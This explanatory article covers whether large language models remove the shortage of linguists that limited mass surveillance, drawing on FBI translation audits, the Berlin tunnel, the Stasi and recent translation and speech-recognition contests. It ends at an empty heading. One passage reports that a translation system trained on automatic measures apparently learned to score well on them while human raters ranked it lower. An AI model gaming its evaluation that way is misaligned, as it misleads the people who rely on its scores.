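# Language models and the translator shortage that limited mass surveillance

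## What the translator bottleneck was and what is claimed about it

Intelligence agencies and police forces intercept calls, messages and documents in many languages, and they have long gathered more than their staff could understand. They employ linguists to listen to, read, translate and judge foreign-language material. The translator bottleneck is the limit that the number of linguists sets on how much of this material is understood. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can translate, summarise, classify and answer questions. They have made it uncertain whether the number of linguists still sets that limit.

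A state gets little use from a recording that nobody can understand in time. On 10 September 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, picked up two messages in Arabic. According to CBS News' *9/10 Message*, they read "tomorrow is zero hour" and "the match begins tomorrow", and nobody translated them until 12 September, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington. The Joint Inquiry by the two congressional intelligence committees confirmed the delay in its *Final Report* (2002), and found that the agencies had backlogs of untranslated material and too few language specialists. Officials who spoke to CBS News thought that one more Arabic linguist on shift would not have prevented the attacks. The messages gave no place and no hint of what would happen, and one official said that they would not have raised an alarm even if they had been translated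 the same day.

Agencies could not easily end the shortage by hiring. Pashto and Dari take Americans years to master, and a former intelligence officer told The Washington Times (2009) that people who reach that level can earn more elsewhere. Five government linguists described their workload anonymously for MIT Technology Review's *Translation in the Age of Terror* (2004), and one of them was among the government's few Dari speakers. *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) notes that security vetting often cannot clear native speakers with family abroad, and that few civilians will accept the danger of a war zone. In 2016 the British armed services together had fewer than 500 people with professional working proficiency in a foreign language.

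### From interception to action

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* divides intelligence work into six steps (planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation) and puts translation under processing, along with decoding. In its 2021 ruling on British interception, the European Court of Human Rights described four stages: intercepting and initially storing communications, searching the stored material for selectors such as a phone number, having analysts examine it, and keeping and using the result. The court held that the intrusion on privacy increases as the process moves along, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *UK's Bulk interception of communications violated Articles 8 and 10* (2021).

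A finer division is more useful for the question of language. An agency collects a communication. Somebody transcribes it if it is speech, and somebody translates it. The agency then triages the collected material, sorting it to decide what a person should look at and in what order. An analyst compares the message with what the agency already knows. Finally, somebody acts by opening an investigation, refusing a visa, making an arrest or ordering a strike.

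Collection can be targeted or bulk. Bulk collection gathers the communications of many people without first choosing each as a target. Similarly, a committee of the US National Academies considered collection bulk if a significant portion of the data has nothing to do with current targets, according to Courthouse News. In one bulk programme, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*.

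In practice, these stages overlap. Agencies often sort material before translating it, because nobody could translate everything, and a linguist on a call would follow the speech, decide whether it mattered and write up the part that did. Analysts were also in short supply. David Anderson, then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, reported in *Investigatory Powers Bill* (2016) that analysts at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, never looked at the vast majority of the items it collected. GCHQ lacked the resources to examine even all the items it knew concerned specific targets.

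The slowest stage caps the output of the whole chain. Suppose that stage *i* can handle *cᵢ* items a day, and that a share *rᵢ* of everything collected has to pass through it. The agency can then deal fully with at most

N = min(c₁/r₁, c₂/r₂, …)

collected items a day. Some invented figures make this concrete. An agency records 100,000 calls a day. Its linguists have to hear every call and can manage 500. One call in ten goes on to the analysts, who can assess 80 a day, enough to cover 800 calls. One in a hundred needs an officer to act, and the officers can take on 20 a day, enough to cover 2,000. N is 500, and the linguists set it. Software that translates all 100,000 calls raises N to 800, because the analysts are now the slowest stage. If software does the analysts' work as well, N becomes 2,000.

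Much depends on how well the software sorts the calls. If it sends one call in five to the analysts, they can cover only 400 calls, fewer than before the agency bought it. If it could pick out the 20 most important of the 100,000 calls, the officers would have exactly as much work as they can do, and the agency would in effect have examined everyone.

### How a language model differs from earlier tools

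Keyword search is the oldest automatic aid. It finds strings of characters, so the searcher has to guess the word, the spelling and the language. By 2005 agencies were combining it with other software. The Los Angeles Times' *Translation Capacity Still Spotty After 9/11* describes staff at a government translation centre who used speech recognition to turn an Arabic television broadcast into text, ran the text through translation software, and searched the result for words such as "bomb".

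Translation programs in the 1950s applied grammar rules and word lists written by people. Statistical systems, some thirty years later, chose the most probable translation based on a large store of earlier ones. In 2016 Google Translate moved to neural networks, which process whole sentences at a time. With all of these systems, a person still had to read the result. Agencies could also search across languages before LLMs arrived. IARPA (2021), the research-funding arm of US intelligence, announced that its MATERIAL programme had produced systems that take a query in English and find relevant speech and text in Kazakh, Swahili, Pashto and other low-resource languages, meaning languages with little digital text or speech for training AI. Those systems used separate components for recognition, translation and retrieval, and an error in one could pass to the next.

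An LLM can translate, search and read in one step. An analyst can give it a month of someone's messages in Pashto and ask in English whether the sender is planning a journey, and with whom. Recordings need speech recognition first, though some newer models take in audio directly. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* stresses that an LLM "matches on meaning, not exact words", so a request for the organisers of a protest can bring up someone whose messages never contain the word "protest". A keyword search for "attack" would have missed "the match begins tomorrow". An LLM might flag it as a possible code phrase, but it might also flag many messages that really are about football.

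A state can build, rent or download a language model. Companies that rent out models set usage policies, which limit what customers may do, and train the models to refuse some requests. These measures give a company little control over an open-weight model, because others can run its files without the company's involvement.

### Surveillance, spying and the human listener

The best-known case that this matters is *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, published in December 2023 by Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School. It starts by using the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired for surveillance reports where a person went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one hired to spy uses a hidden microphone or a tapped phone to report what the person said. Most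 other writers use "surveillance" for both.

Surveillance was expensive when somebody had to follow the target around. Phones, credit cards and email services made it cheap enough to do on a mass scale, but spying remained limited because a person still had to listen to a wiretap and make sense of the conversation. Chinese censors could block posts that contained particular words, but Schneier calls that "coarse and easy to bypass". In his account, generative AI replaces the listener. It can summarize an hour-long meeting in a page and sort millions of conversations by topic. Because agencies keep what they collect, they can also search past conversations to find out who has talked about a subject in the last month, whether somebody told a suspect to act, or who intends to go to a demonstration.

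Schneier repeated the argument almost unchanged in a journal article, *AI and Spying* (2026), which still describes mass spying as "about to" begin. He switched to the present tense in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (July 2026), written with Jon Penney, who studies how people censor themselves when they believe they are being watched. They say work that used to require human analysts is "now automated".

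The evidence behind that change of tense is weaker than the argument. Schneier's footnotes on what the tools can do point mostly to commercial products, including a meeting summariser and a system that sorts the conversations of car passengers. Agencies' use of such tools is almost entirely secret, as the campaign group Privacy International complains in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026). Its accompanying report on the UK lists summarisation and translation among the likely uses, inferred from leaks, procurement notices and public statements. Officials have been open about their hopes for AI. David DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" the tasks that take analysts days or weeks.

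Schneier writes about labour in general and barely mentions language. Even a tapped call in English needs a listener. The translator bottleneck was the most severe form of this labour limit, because the listener also had to be one of a few hundred people who knew the language and could pass a security check.

### Three claims that travel together

Statements about AI and interception often combine several claims. *Multi-Language Intelligence Models*, by the foresight firm Envisioning, describes technology for "comprehensive surveillance" of the world's information "without the bottlenecks inherent in human translation workflows". That description makes claims about translation, understanding and how much a state can watch, and each needs different evidence.

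Translation is no longer scarce if a machine can quickly and cheaply turn intercepted messages into readable text from any language the agency needs. Researchers can test this one language at a time, and they may find that machines can do it for Russian but not for a dialect of Dari.

The claim that understanding at scale is no longer scarce implies that software can interpret messages as well as translate them, as human linguists did. For example, a Persian shopkeeper who tells a customer that the goods are worth nothing is observing a courtesy called *taarof*, so a correct word-for-word translation would mislead. The software has to recognize such courtesies, along with jokes, nicknames and code words, reliably enough to rank millions of messages.

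Neither claim alone shows that monitoring is no longer limited. That would also require spare capacity at every other stage of the chain, including among the officers at the end of it. Academics usually claim less. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) claims that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance at scale, and *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an earlier warning that language models could make mass surveillance and censorship cheaper. Lower costs let a state monitor more, but not without limit.

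Critics dispute different steps of this argument. The Foreign Policy Research Institute holds that AI makes too many errors in low-resource languages, dialect and live speech to replace military linguists, though it concedes that machines beat people on "quantity, speed, and cost", which may be enough for a first rough sort. Another objection is that when real targets are a tiny share of the population (a low base rate), most of what even an accurate system flags will be false positives, meaning harmless messages or people. Someone also has to follow up whatever the system finds, and GCHQ could not get through the traffic of targets it already had. A final objection is that the law restricts surveillance. Section 702, the part of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act on collecting foreigners' communications without individual warrants, comes with rules on each query (a search of communications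 already collected, often by name or number) and on minimisation, which limits how agencies keep, use and share what falls outside a surveillance order's purpose. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* argues, however, that LLMs weaken these rules.

### Whom the language barrier shielded

The translator shortage protected some people more than others. Police and intelligence services employ many people who speak the state's main language, so citizens who speak it were protected only by the shortage of listeners. The extra protection went to people whose language most of the state's employees did not know, such as foreigners abroad, linguistic minorities at home, immigrant communities and populations under occupation. The Bahamas was an exception, because most people there speak English and language did not keep the NSA from understanding the calls it recorded. Foreigners also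 have the weakest legal protection, so losing a practical one is more serious for them. The NSA had close to 350,000 foreign targets under Section 702 in 2025.

The translator shortage limited host and home governments differently in monitoring diasporas. Police in the host country may be unable to read what an exile writes in Uyghur or Persian, while the government the exile fled can read it easily. In transnational repression, where a state monitors, threatens or harms its critics abroad, the home state has many native speakers but did not have enough of them to read everyone's writing. It may also benefit from machine translation once exiles and their children start writing in the language of their new country.

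Occupying armies relied on local interpreters to get past the language barrier, and an interpreter could soften or change what was said. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, arguing for more soldiers with language skills, recalls Vietnamese interpreters who altered translations to avoid upsetting their American employers, and warnings to American officers that Iraqi interpreters might have an agenda of their own. An army would see this as a defect, but for the people being interpreted it could be a danger or a protection, depending on the interpreter.

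Poor software can protect people even from a government that speaks their language. Azerbaijani is the main language of Azerbaijan, but technology companies have neglected it. Geybulla, a critic of the government, told Coda Story that she was "totally against training the algorithm" to moderate posts in Azerbaijani. She would welcome less hate speech and incitement, which moderators look for, but the government jails people for what they say online. She suspects that it still relies on Soviet methods to find them, and she expects that better automatic flagging would make the repression worse.

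## Audits and archives on the shortage of linguists

The fullest public record of the translator bottleneck comes from audits of the FBI's translation programme in 2004, 2005 and 2009 by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. Nearly all of the recordings the auditors counted came from wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the FBI places on foreign powers and their suspected agents. Although agents had chosen these lines specifically rather than collecting in bulk, the FBI never listened to a large part of what it recorded.

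### Half a million unheard hours

*The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program* (2004), an audit by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, found that from October 2001 to the end of 2003 the FBI collected about 1.68 million hours of audio in the languages it needed for counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Its linguists left 30 per cent of it unreviewed. Of the unreviewed hours, 123,638 were in languages that the FBI mostly met in terrorism cases, and 370,840 were in languages it mostly met in counterintelligence cases. A senior official told the auditors for the office's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005) that a linguist only had to listen to a recording to "review" it, and that a written summary or translation was further work.

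The FBI had been hiring as fast as its budget allowed, and its number of linguists rose 37 per cent, from 883 in 2001 to 1,214 in April 2004. But the audio it collected each year in these languages grew by 54 per cent between the 2001 and 2003 fiscal years, and the pages of text in the main terrorism languages (Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Pashto) grew more than sixfold. After the FBI's director appealed for linguists in September 2001, more than 20,000 people applied within a month. Language tests, interviews, polygraphs and background checks eliminated over 90 per cent of the applicants the FBI processed, and the process took about 13 months for those who succeeded. By April 2004 the FBI had hired 626 linguists since the attacks, but so many others had left that it gained only 331. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the number of Arabic linguists rose from 70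 to 216, and the number of Pashto linguists from one to eight.

The total number of linguists is a poor guide to the shortage. For planning, the FBI assumed that one full-time linguist could review 1,000 hours of audio or 50,000 pages of text a year. By that standard, it needed about 760 full-time linguists to review the 720,000 hours and two million pages it collected in the 2003 fiscal year. In April 2004 it had about 400 linguists on staff and 800 on contract. The contractors on these cases averaged 29 hours a week, so the total was equivalent to roughly 980 full-time linguists. The FBI had fewer during 2003, but by this measure it had nearly enough.

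Linguists are not interchangeable, however. Someone who knows Russian cannot clear a queue of Pashto calls, and the FBI had nobody of its own for 16 of the 72 languages in which it received material. Linguists also had other work. Cases heading for trial took the most proficient of them away for months to write verbatim translations and testify in court. In criminal wiretaps, which come under a different law from FISA, the FBI could not send the recordings to a linguist in another city, so it sent the linguist. (That law makes an allowance for the shortage: if nobody who knows the language is available, agents may do the minimisation afterwards.)

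Some of the delay came from how the FBI sent, stored and tracked recordings, which faster translation would not have fixed. The FBI required its linguists to review al-Qaeda recordings within 12 hours of interception. In April 2004, 36 per cent of the al-Qaeda recordings that field offices forwarded to the translation centre at headquarters took longer than that to arrive. When an office's storage system filled up, it deleted old recordings automatically, and at three of eight offices it may have deleted al-Qaeda recordings that nobody had reviewed. In a letter to newspapers that October, the FBI replied that the system had erased only digital copies and that the originals were safe in an archive. But the archive did not record which of them a linguist had already heard, so linguists would have to review every recording in a retrieved batch again.

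### Why the FBI counted 2,800 hours

The same letter disputed the audit's main number. The FBI said it had no backlog in its highest-priority terrorism investigations and a backlog of 2,800 hours in certain lower-priority ones, less than one per cent of its counterterrorism audio. The auditors' figure was more than 40 times as large, mostly because the two sides counted different things.

The auditors calculated the unreviewed hours in each language by subtracting the hours reviewed from the hours collected, which FBI offices reported in a quarterly survey. The survey did not separate terrorism cases from others, so an unreviewed Arabic call from a spying case counted toward the 123,638 hours. The audit warned that recordings in these languages might come from either kind of case, but newspapers wrongly reported the figure as counterterrorism audio.

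The FBI also ran a monthly survey that listed recordings by terrorism case, and it showed a backlog of 24,786 hours at the end of 2003. The field offices then removed duplicates between offices, recordings from inactive cases, and recordings collected from the wrong source because of a technical fault. That left 4,086 hours in April 2004. The 2,800 hours in the FBI's letter appears to be a later figure of the same kind.

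| Date | Unreviewed hours in languages linked to terrorism, all cases | Unreviewed hours in terrorism cases, before refinement | Unreviewed hours in terrorism cases, after the FBI's refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2003 | 123,638 | 24,786 | 4,086 (April 2004) |
| March 2005 | – | 38,514 | 8,354 |
| September 2008 | – | about 47,000 | 4,770 (one system only) |

The FBI was right that the largest figure overstated the unheard terrorism audio, but its own figure was less reassuring than the letter suggested. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the refined backlog had doubled by March 2005. None of it was in the FBI's top category of terrorism case, but 72 per cent was in the second of five priority levels and 27 per cent in the third. In *Press Response Regarding OIG Audit on Language Services* (2005), the FBI answered that a backlog of 1.5 per cent of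 the terrorism audio was small and showed that its system of priorities worked.

That system was a response to the shortage. A July 2002 rule required linguists to review all al-Qaeda material within 12 hours. In 2005 the FBI's deputy director told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that the FBI had come to see the rule as unreasonable, partly because it had too few linguists and partly because some al-Qaeda cases mattered less than others. The new goal was to review the most important material within 24 hours. Auditors checked eight offices on three days that April, and three had failed to meet this goal on all three days.

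The dispute resumed after the 2009 audit. Glenn Fine, the inspector general whose office had carried out all three audits, told Congress that the FBI's raw data showed nearly 47,000 unreviewed hours in terrorism cases (Fine, 2010, *Recent Inspector General Reports Concerning the Federal Bureau of Investigation*). The FBI had reduced the figure to 4,770 by removing duplicates, recordings tied to expired court orders, and recordings that contained only English. Fine accepted some of these deletions but pointed out that nobody had verified them and that they covered only one storage system. He thought the true number lay between the two figures.

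Counterintelligence recordings made up most of the backlog every year, and the FBI did not dispute that much of this audio went unheard. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2010) puts the unreviewed audio for 2003 to 2008 at 1.2 million of 4.8 million hours, and the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, notes that 1.1 million of those unreviewed hours were counterintelligence recordings. The *Department of Justice Statement for the Record* (2010) said the FBI's policy was to review all terrorism audio, but that there was too much counterintelligence audio, which made up more than 80 per cent of the FISA total. The department expected that no one would ever listen to some low-priority recordings.

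The smaller count is better for judging whether the FBI was neglecting its most urgent cases, and the larger one for judging how much of what a state records its employees actually hear. By the larger count, FBI employees heard about three quarters, even though the agency was rich, had more than a thousand linguists and had chosen the lines in advance.

Hiring did not close the gap later in the decade. The number of FBI linguists fell from 1,338 in March 2005 to 1,298 in September 2008. The average time to hire a contract linguist rose to 19 months, and in 2008 the FBI met its hiring target in only two of 14 critical languages. A consulting firm that studied the hiring process after the first audit had found that nobody was working on the application for over 70 per cent of the time it took.

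### What was in the backlog

Some of the unreviewed audio was in English and needed no linguist. In June 2002 the FBI opened an English Monitoring Facility because it had found that employees who knew only English could review considerable volumes of its FISA recordings. The deletions of 2008 show that English-only recordings were still being counted in the foreign-language backlog six years later. The FBI was short of listeners as well as linguists, and English calls waited in the same queue as Arabic ones until someone identified the language.

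The FBI's systems could not reliably filter out recordings of white noise, modem tones and unintelligible sound. At the Washington field office, contractors found a way to remove some unintelligible recordings before they reached the linguists. This fairly crude sorting, which involved no translation, removed almost 30,000 calls lasting over 1,800 hours in April 2004 alone. By the FBI's own standard, that is nearly two years of work for one linguist.

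The FBI was also using software to decide what people read, well before language models. The 2009 audit found that linguists had reviewed all 4.8 million pages of text that the FBI collected between 2006 and 2008, but that nobody had reviewed 14.2 million of its 46 million electronic files, such as emails and web pages. The Justice Department objected to calling these a backlog. It said that automated tools ranked the files and that paying people to go through all of them would waste money. An unreviewed file might therefore have been waiting for a linguist, or a program might have ranked it too low for anyone to open. The auditors were not persuaded that this amounted to a plan, and Fine told Congress that the FBI had no strategy for keeping pace with its growing collection of files.

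The audits cannot show whether any of the unheard material mattered. The auditors wrote in 2004 that it might contain no critical intelligence, and that they were not suggesting that the FBI go back and review it all. Savage (2009) noted in the New York Times article *F.B.I. Is Slow to Translate Intelligence, Report Says* that the last audit gave no example of a suspect whom the FBI had caught late because of a delay in reviewing material. That is weak evidence that nothing was lost, since any warnings in unplayed recordings would still be unknown. The FBI argued that counterintelligence recordings lose value with age, but it could not say how many of its unheard hours were worthless.

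The audits also do not show that the shortage protected the people on the recordings. The auditors counted hours of audio and did not ask who was speaking. The FBI archived its recordings, so a caller whose conversations had not been reviewed was safe only until an agent became interested in that person and a linguist was free to listen.

Linguists could also miss the meaning of the calls they reviewed. They were the first to judge whether a call mattered, and they had to catch coded words and hints from speakers who suspected that the FBI was listening. By April 2004, supervisors at four FBI sites had completed 151 checks of experienced linguists' work and rated 17 unsatisfactory. The checks covered only some of the linguists, and supervisors often skipped them because the same overworked people had to do them. But with about one check in nine unsatisfactory, software could match the linguists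 it replaces without being perfect.

### The Berlin tapes and the messages of 10 September

Intelligence agencies faced this problem long before the FBI's auditors measured it. In 1955 the CIA and the British Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) dug a tunnel into East Berlin and tapped cables that the Soviet army used. According to an NSA account, the taps covered three cables with 172 circuits of 18 channels each, and 150 machines taped the telephone calls. The tapes went to London, where Russian émigrés transcribed and translated them.

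Soviet authorities closed the tunnel in April 1956, after about 11 months. *After the Tunnel*, an article by Freeman of GCHQ, describes the large backlog of tapes that remained. SIS ran the transcription unit and the CIA paid most of its costs. The agencies had turned to émigrés because the CIA needed many native Russian speakers at once and could not find them elsewhere. According to *The Berlin Tunnel Operation* (1968), a declassified internal CIA history, processing ended in September 1958, more than three years after the taping began. By then the London staff, which had peaked at 317 people, had fully transcribed 368,000 Soviet conversations.

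Secrecy made the shortage worse. The CIA's security rules kept people from other agencies away from the tunnel material, and the CIA did not tell the NSA, which also employed linguists, about the operation until a month after the tapping began. The FBI had a similar problem half a century later, when it had to compete with other intelligence agencies for the few Arabic and Pashto speakers who could pass a security check.

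In the Berlin case the agencies accepted the delay because much of what they learned about Soviet forces would stay useful. By contrast, the two Arabic messages of 10 September 2001 went untranslated until 12 September, a delay that would have counted as a failure under the FBI's later 12-hour rule. But the messages were so vague that even this best-known case does not clearly show that the translator shortage did any harm.

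### Searchable speech at the NSA

By then the NSA was already trying to automate some of the listening. In 2015 The Intercept described the agency's speech software, using files that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The software turned calls into rough transcripts or strings of speech sounds that analysts could search for a word. Searching by sound can find names and places that are in no dictionary. Staff were calling the idea "Google for Voice" by 2006, and the agency used such tools on calls from Iraq, Afghanistan and Latin America. The files did not make clear how much of the NSA's total collection the software covered.

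These tools saved linguists time mostly by using keyword searches to pick out the few recordings worth hearing. Transcripts saved less time when a linguist still had to read them. The FBI's planning standard treated an hour of audio as equivalent to 50 pages of text. An hour of unbroken talk at 150 words a minute fills about 30 pages of 300 words, so by that standard even a perfect transcript in the original language would take a linguist about 60 per cent as long as the recording. The NSA still needed linguists, in part because somebody who knew the language had to choose the keywords.

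### The Stasi's staff

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, faced almost no language barrier at home, because most of the people it watched there spoke German, as its officers did. One department opened letters and another tapped telephones, and both could do most of their work without translators. The Stasi still needed a large staff. Historians who have worked through its records count 91,015 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 of the country's roughly 16.4 million inhabitants, and about 189,000 informants. Economists have since found lower levels of trust in places where the Stasi had more informants.

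No other state in the Soviet bloc had a secret police as large for its population as East Germany's, and few governments could afford one that size. At the Stasi's ratio, the United States would have needed about 1.7 million officers in 2010, when the FBI had a little over 30,000 employees in all. The East German case suggests that mass surveillance remains difficult even when the listeners know the language. The Stasi still had to pay thousands of listeners, and it relied heavily on informants to report what friends and colleagues said in rooms where it had no microphones.

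The Stasi was limited by the number of people it could employ, and it was willing to employ a great many. A government ready to spend as much as East Germany did would still have had to find speakers if few of its officials knew the population's language. The FBI had money and more than 20,000 applicants, but after two and a half years it had eight people who could listen to a call in Pashto.

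## Tests of machine translation and speech recognition

To replace one of the FBI's eight Pashto linguists, software would have to transcribe a recording and translate it into English accurately enough for an officer to act on the result, or at least to decide which calls a person should hear. Researchers test transcription and translation in public contests every year. The best systems now match professional translators on written text in widely used languages, but they do much worse on casual speech in dialect over a poor line, which is closer to what a wiretap records.

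### From a recorded call to a translated text

Software often translates a call in two steps. A speech recogniser transcribes the call in its original language, and a translation program, now usually an LLM, translates the transcript into the analyst's language. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) describes the recogniser that the Dubai company EchoNova uses to answer Arabic customer-service calls. The recogniser cuts long recordings into 30-second windows that overlap by two seconds, transcribes each window one fragment of text at a time, and joins the results. An LLM then works from that text.

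An intelligence agency needs to know which language it has recorded before it can choose a speech recogniser. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in processing spoken Arabic. The organisers' own software identified the dialect correctly in 81 per cent of recordings that resembled its training data, but in only 29 per cent of recordings from new sources. The best contestant reached 56 per cent. Recognisers that cover many dialects at once make identification less important, and no team used it in the contest's test on mixed dialects.

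The other route uses one model that takes in audio and writes the translation directly. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (Ugan, Züfle and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift toward models that infer from a plain-language request what to do with a recording and which language to answer in. Such a model can in principle use tone of voice and hesitation, which a transcript mostly loses. But if it translates straight into English, it leaves no text in the original language for a linguist to check. EchoNova chose the two-step route partly because it can check the text at every stage and replace the LLM without retraining the recogniser.

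In the two-step route, the translation program works only from the transcript, so every mistake in the transcript carries over into the translation. If a caller says, in another language, "do not bring the car tomorrow, wait for my call", and the recogniser misses the word for "not", the program receives a well-formed sentence with the opposite meaning and translates it correctly. An LLM that summarises the call will report that somebody is bringing a car, and nothing in the English will look wrong.

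The rest of the conversation might reveal a translation mistake, but using it as context can also spread the mistake to later turns. *AlexandriaX 2026* (2026) covers a contest in translating conversations into Arabic dialects. One team improved its results slightly by translating whole conversations together. Another found that its system did worse when given its own earlier translations than when given no earlier turns.

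A single model can also misrecognize words, but it does not have to choose one wrong word before translating. Its weakness is that it learns best from recordings paired with translations, which are rare for most languages.

### How researchers score the results

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate. Researchers compare the software's transcript with one made by a person, count the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words (N) in the human transcript:

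WER = (S + D + I) / N

The caller's sentence has ten words. A recogniser that drops "not" makes one error, so its word error rate is 10 per cent, but it reverses the instruction. A recogniser that writes "do not bring a car tomorrow um wait for the call" makes two substitutions and one insertion, so its rate is 30 per cent, but it keeps the meaning. Word error rate counts every word equally, although an analyst cares most about names, times, places and words like "not".

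Scoring speech recognition against a reference transcript exaggerates errors in dialects that have no standard spelling, because a transcript that a native speaker would accept may be spelled differently from the reference. Sullivan and colleagues found that ignoring different spellings of a single Arabic letter removed about 2 per cent of the errors in one of their tests. They regard that as the minimum share that spelling could account for.

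Translations are harder to score, because a sentence can have many good ones. BLEU, the oldest common measure, scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. If the human translation is "do not bring the car tomorrow", BLEU would score "do bring the car tomorrow" above "leave the car at home tomorrow", though only the second keeps the meaning. A related measure, chrF, compares runs of characters. Newer measures such as COMET use models trained on human ratings, and some researchers ask an LLM to judge.

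Human ratings remain the most trusted test of machine translation. In the main translation contest, an annotator who knows both languages marks each error as minor or major and then scores the passage from 0 to 100.

### Written text in widely used languages

That contest is part of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 systems, including general-purpose LLMs and online translation services. The organisers chose the hardest passages they could find in news articles, social media posts and video speech, and added fiction and other texts. People then rated the best systems' translations in 16 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs. Professional human translations were available for 15 pairs and were in the top group in six.

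Gemini scored 83.4 for translation from English into Russian, and the human translation scored 70.5. The organisers caution that the annotators' taste may have affected the results, and that the human translations did not go through the checks that a sworn or published translation would. But an intelligence agency's linguists do not always work to that standard either.

Every pair in the human evaluation started from English, Czech or Japanese, and none went into English. The NSA and the FBI need translation into English, so the results are less relevant to them, although models usually write English better than other languages. Governments that watch their critics abroad need translation out of English, and the 2025 results show that software could already translate English posts into good Russian (83.4) or Chinese (88.4).

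Automatic scores were misleading in the same contest. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system from the Chinese company Tencent, had the best automatic scores in every language pair but one, but human raters placed it well below the best systems in several pairs. Its developers had used automatic measures as a training signal, so it had probably learned to produce translations that score well on them. Much of the published scoring for 2026 is automatic, so the same problem could affect those results. WMT (2026) planned to have people compare all the entries and included requests to preserve slang and emotional style.

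*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Canadian company Cohere, used an LLM to score translations of the 2026 test set. Cohere's own model, tuned partly with an LLM as judge, scored 84.4, and Google Translate scored 68.2. The paper discloses that its lead author helps to organise the contest. The comparison is still useful for the models that anyone can download. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 79.5, so a state with modest computing resources could itself run a translator not far behind the leaders, with no company able to refuse its requests.

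*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the entries with another automatic judge. Human translators who corrected a machine's draft came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while those who started from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge may give higher scores to text that resembles machine output. If the ranking is right, linguists would produce better translations by correcting machine drafts than by starting from scratch, and probably more of them.

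### Dialect, mixed languages and bad lines

Speech is harder to translate than text, even for the systems that do best on text. In the 2025 WMT results, the top system scored lowest on speech in ten of 14 language pairs. From English into Estonian, it scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. The speech came from YouTube clips, and the organisers blamed the low scores on errors in the automatic transcripts. These were made with Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released for anyone to download.

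The accuracy of speech recognition in Arabic depends heavily on the kind of speech. People write and broadcast in Modern Standard Arabic but talk to each other in regional dialects, and recognisers have been trained on far more of the standard form. In October 2026, Khaled and colleagues tested 12 recognisers on 120 hours of speech. EchoNova's own system had the lowest overall error rate, 11.7 per cent, followed by Microsoft's at 13.5 per cent. That lead shrank by more than half on clips where differences in how the two systems write numbers and English words could not affect the score.

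| Speech tested | Lowest word error rate (%) | Whisper large-v3 (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 5.6 | 14.7 | Khaled and colleagues |
| Egyptian | 9.5 | 28.1 | Khaled and colleagues |
| Saudi | 14.7 | 31.1 | Khaled and colleagues |
| Syrian | 20.0 | 39.6 | Khaled and colleagues |
| Lebanese | 23.1 | 45.4 | Khaled and colleagues |
| Several dialects, unlabelled | 44.2 | 57.9 | Sullivan and colleagues |
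| Several dialects, very poor audio | 43.2 | 81.4 | Sullivan and colleagues |

The two tests used different recordings and scoring rules, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Whisper's column shows how much recognisers have improved in about three years. On Egyptian speech, the best system now makes a third as many errors as Whisper. The last two rows show how much remains difficult.

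For the test in the last row, the organisers reduced the audio to 4,000 samples a second to imitate a very weak connection. An ordinary phone line carries 8,000, so most intercepted calls should sound better. But the contest's recordings lacked some other problems of wiretaps, such as two people talking at once.

Researchers have long tested speech recognition on telephone calls, mostly in English. In 2016 Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system had an error rate of 5.8 per cent on calls between strangers who had been given a topic, and 11.0 per cent on calls between friends and relatives. Professional transcribers had rates of 5.9 and 11.3 per cent on the same calls. Casual talk between people who know each other is hard for human listeners too, so a recogniser with an error rate near 10 per cent may already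 be about as good as the person it replaces. By that rough standard, software has caught up with people on Egyptian Arabic but not on Lebanese.

Mixing languages protects speakers less than one might expect. Sullivan and colleagues included a test on recordings of Tunisians who switched into French or English within a sentence. The top five teams had error rates of roughly 15 per cent, judging from the effect of the spelling correction. The recordings came from talks and podcasts, where people speak clearly to an audience.

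In the same contest, systems did badly at translating speech from eight Arabic dialects directly into English. The best entry had a BLEU score of 14.2 overall, with 27.5 for Jordanian speech and 0.4 for Emirati. The near-zero score suggests that the system broke down on Emirati, since EchoNova's recogniser transcribed that dialect with an error rate under 19 per cent. Few teams entered, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-funded agency could do.

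### Invented text in transcripts and translations

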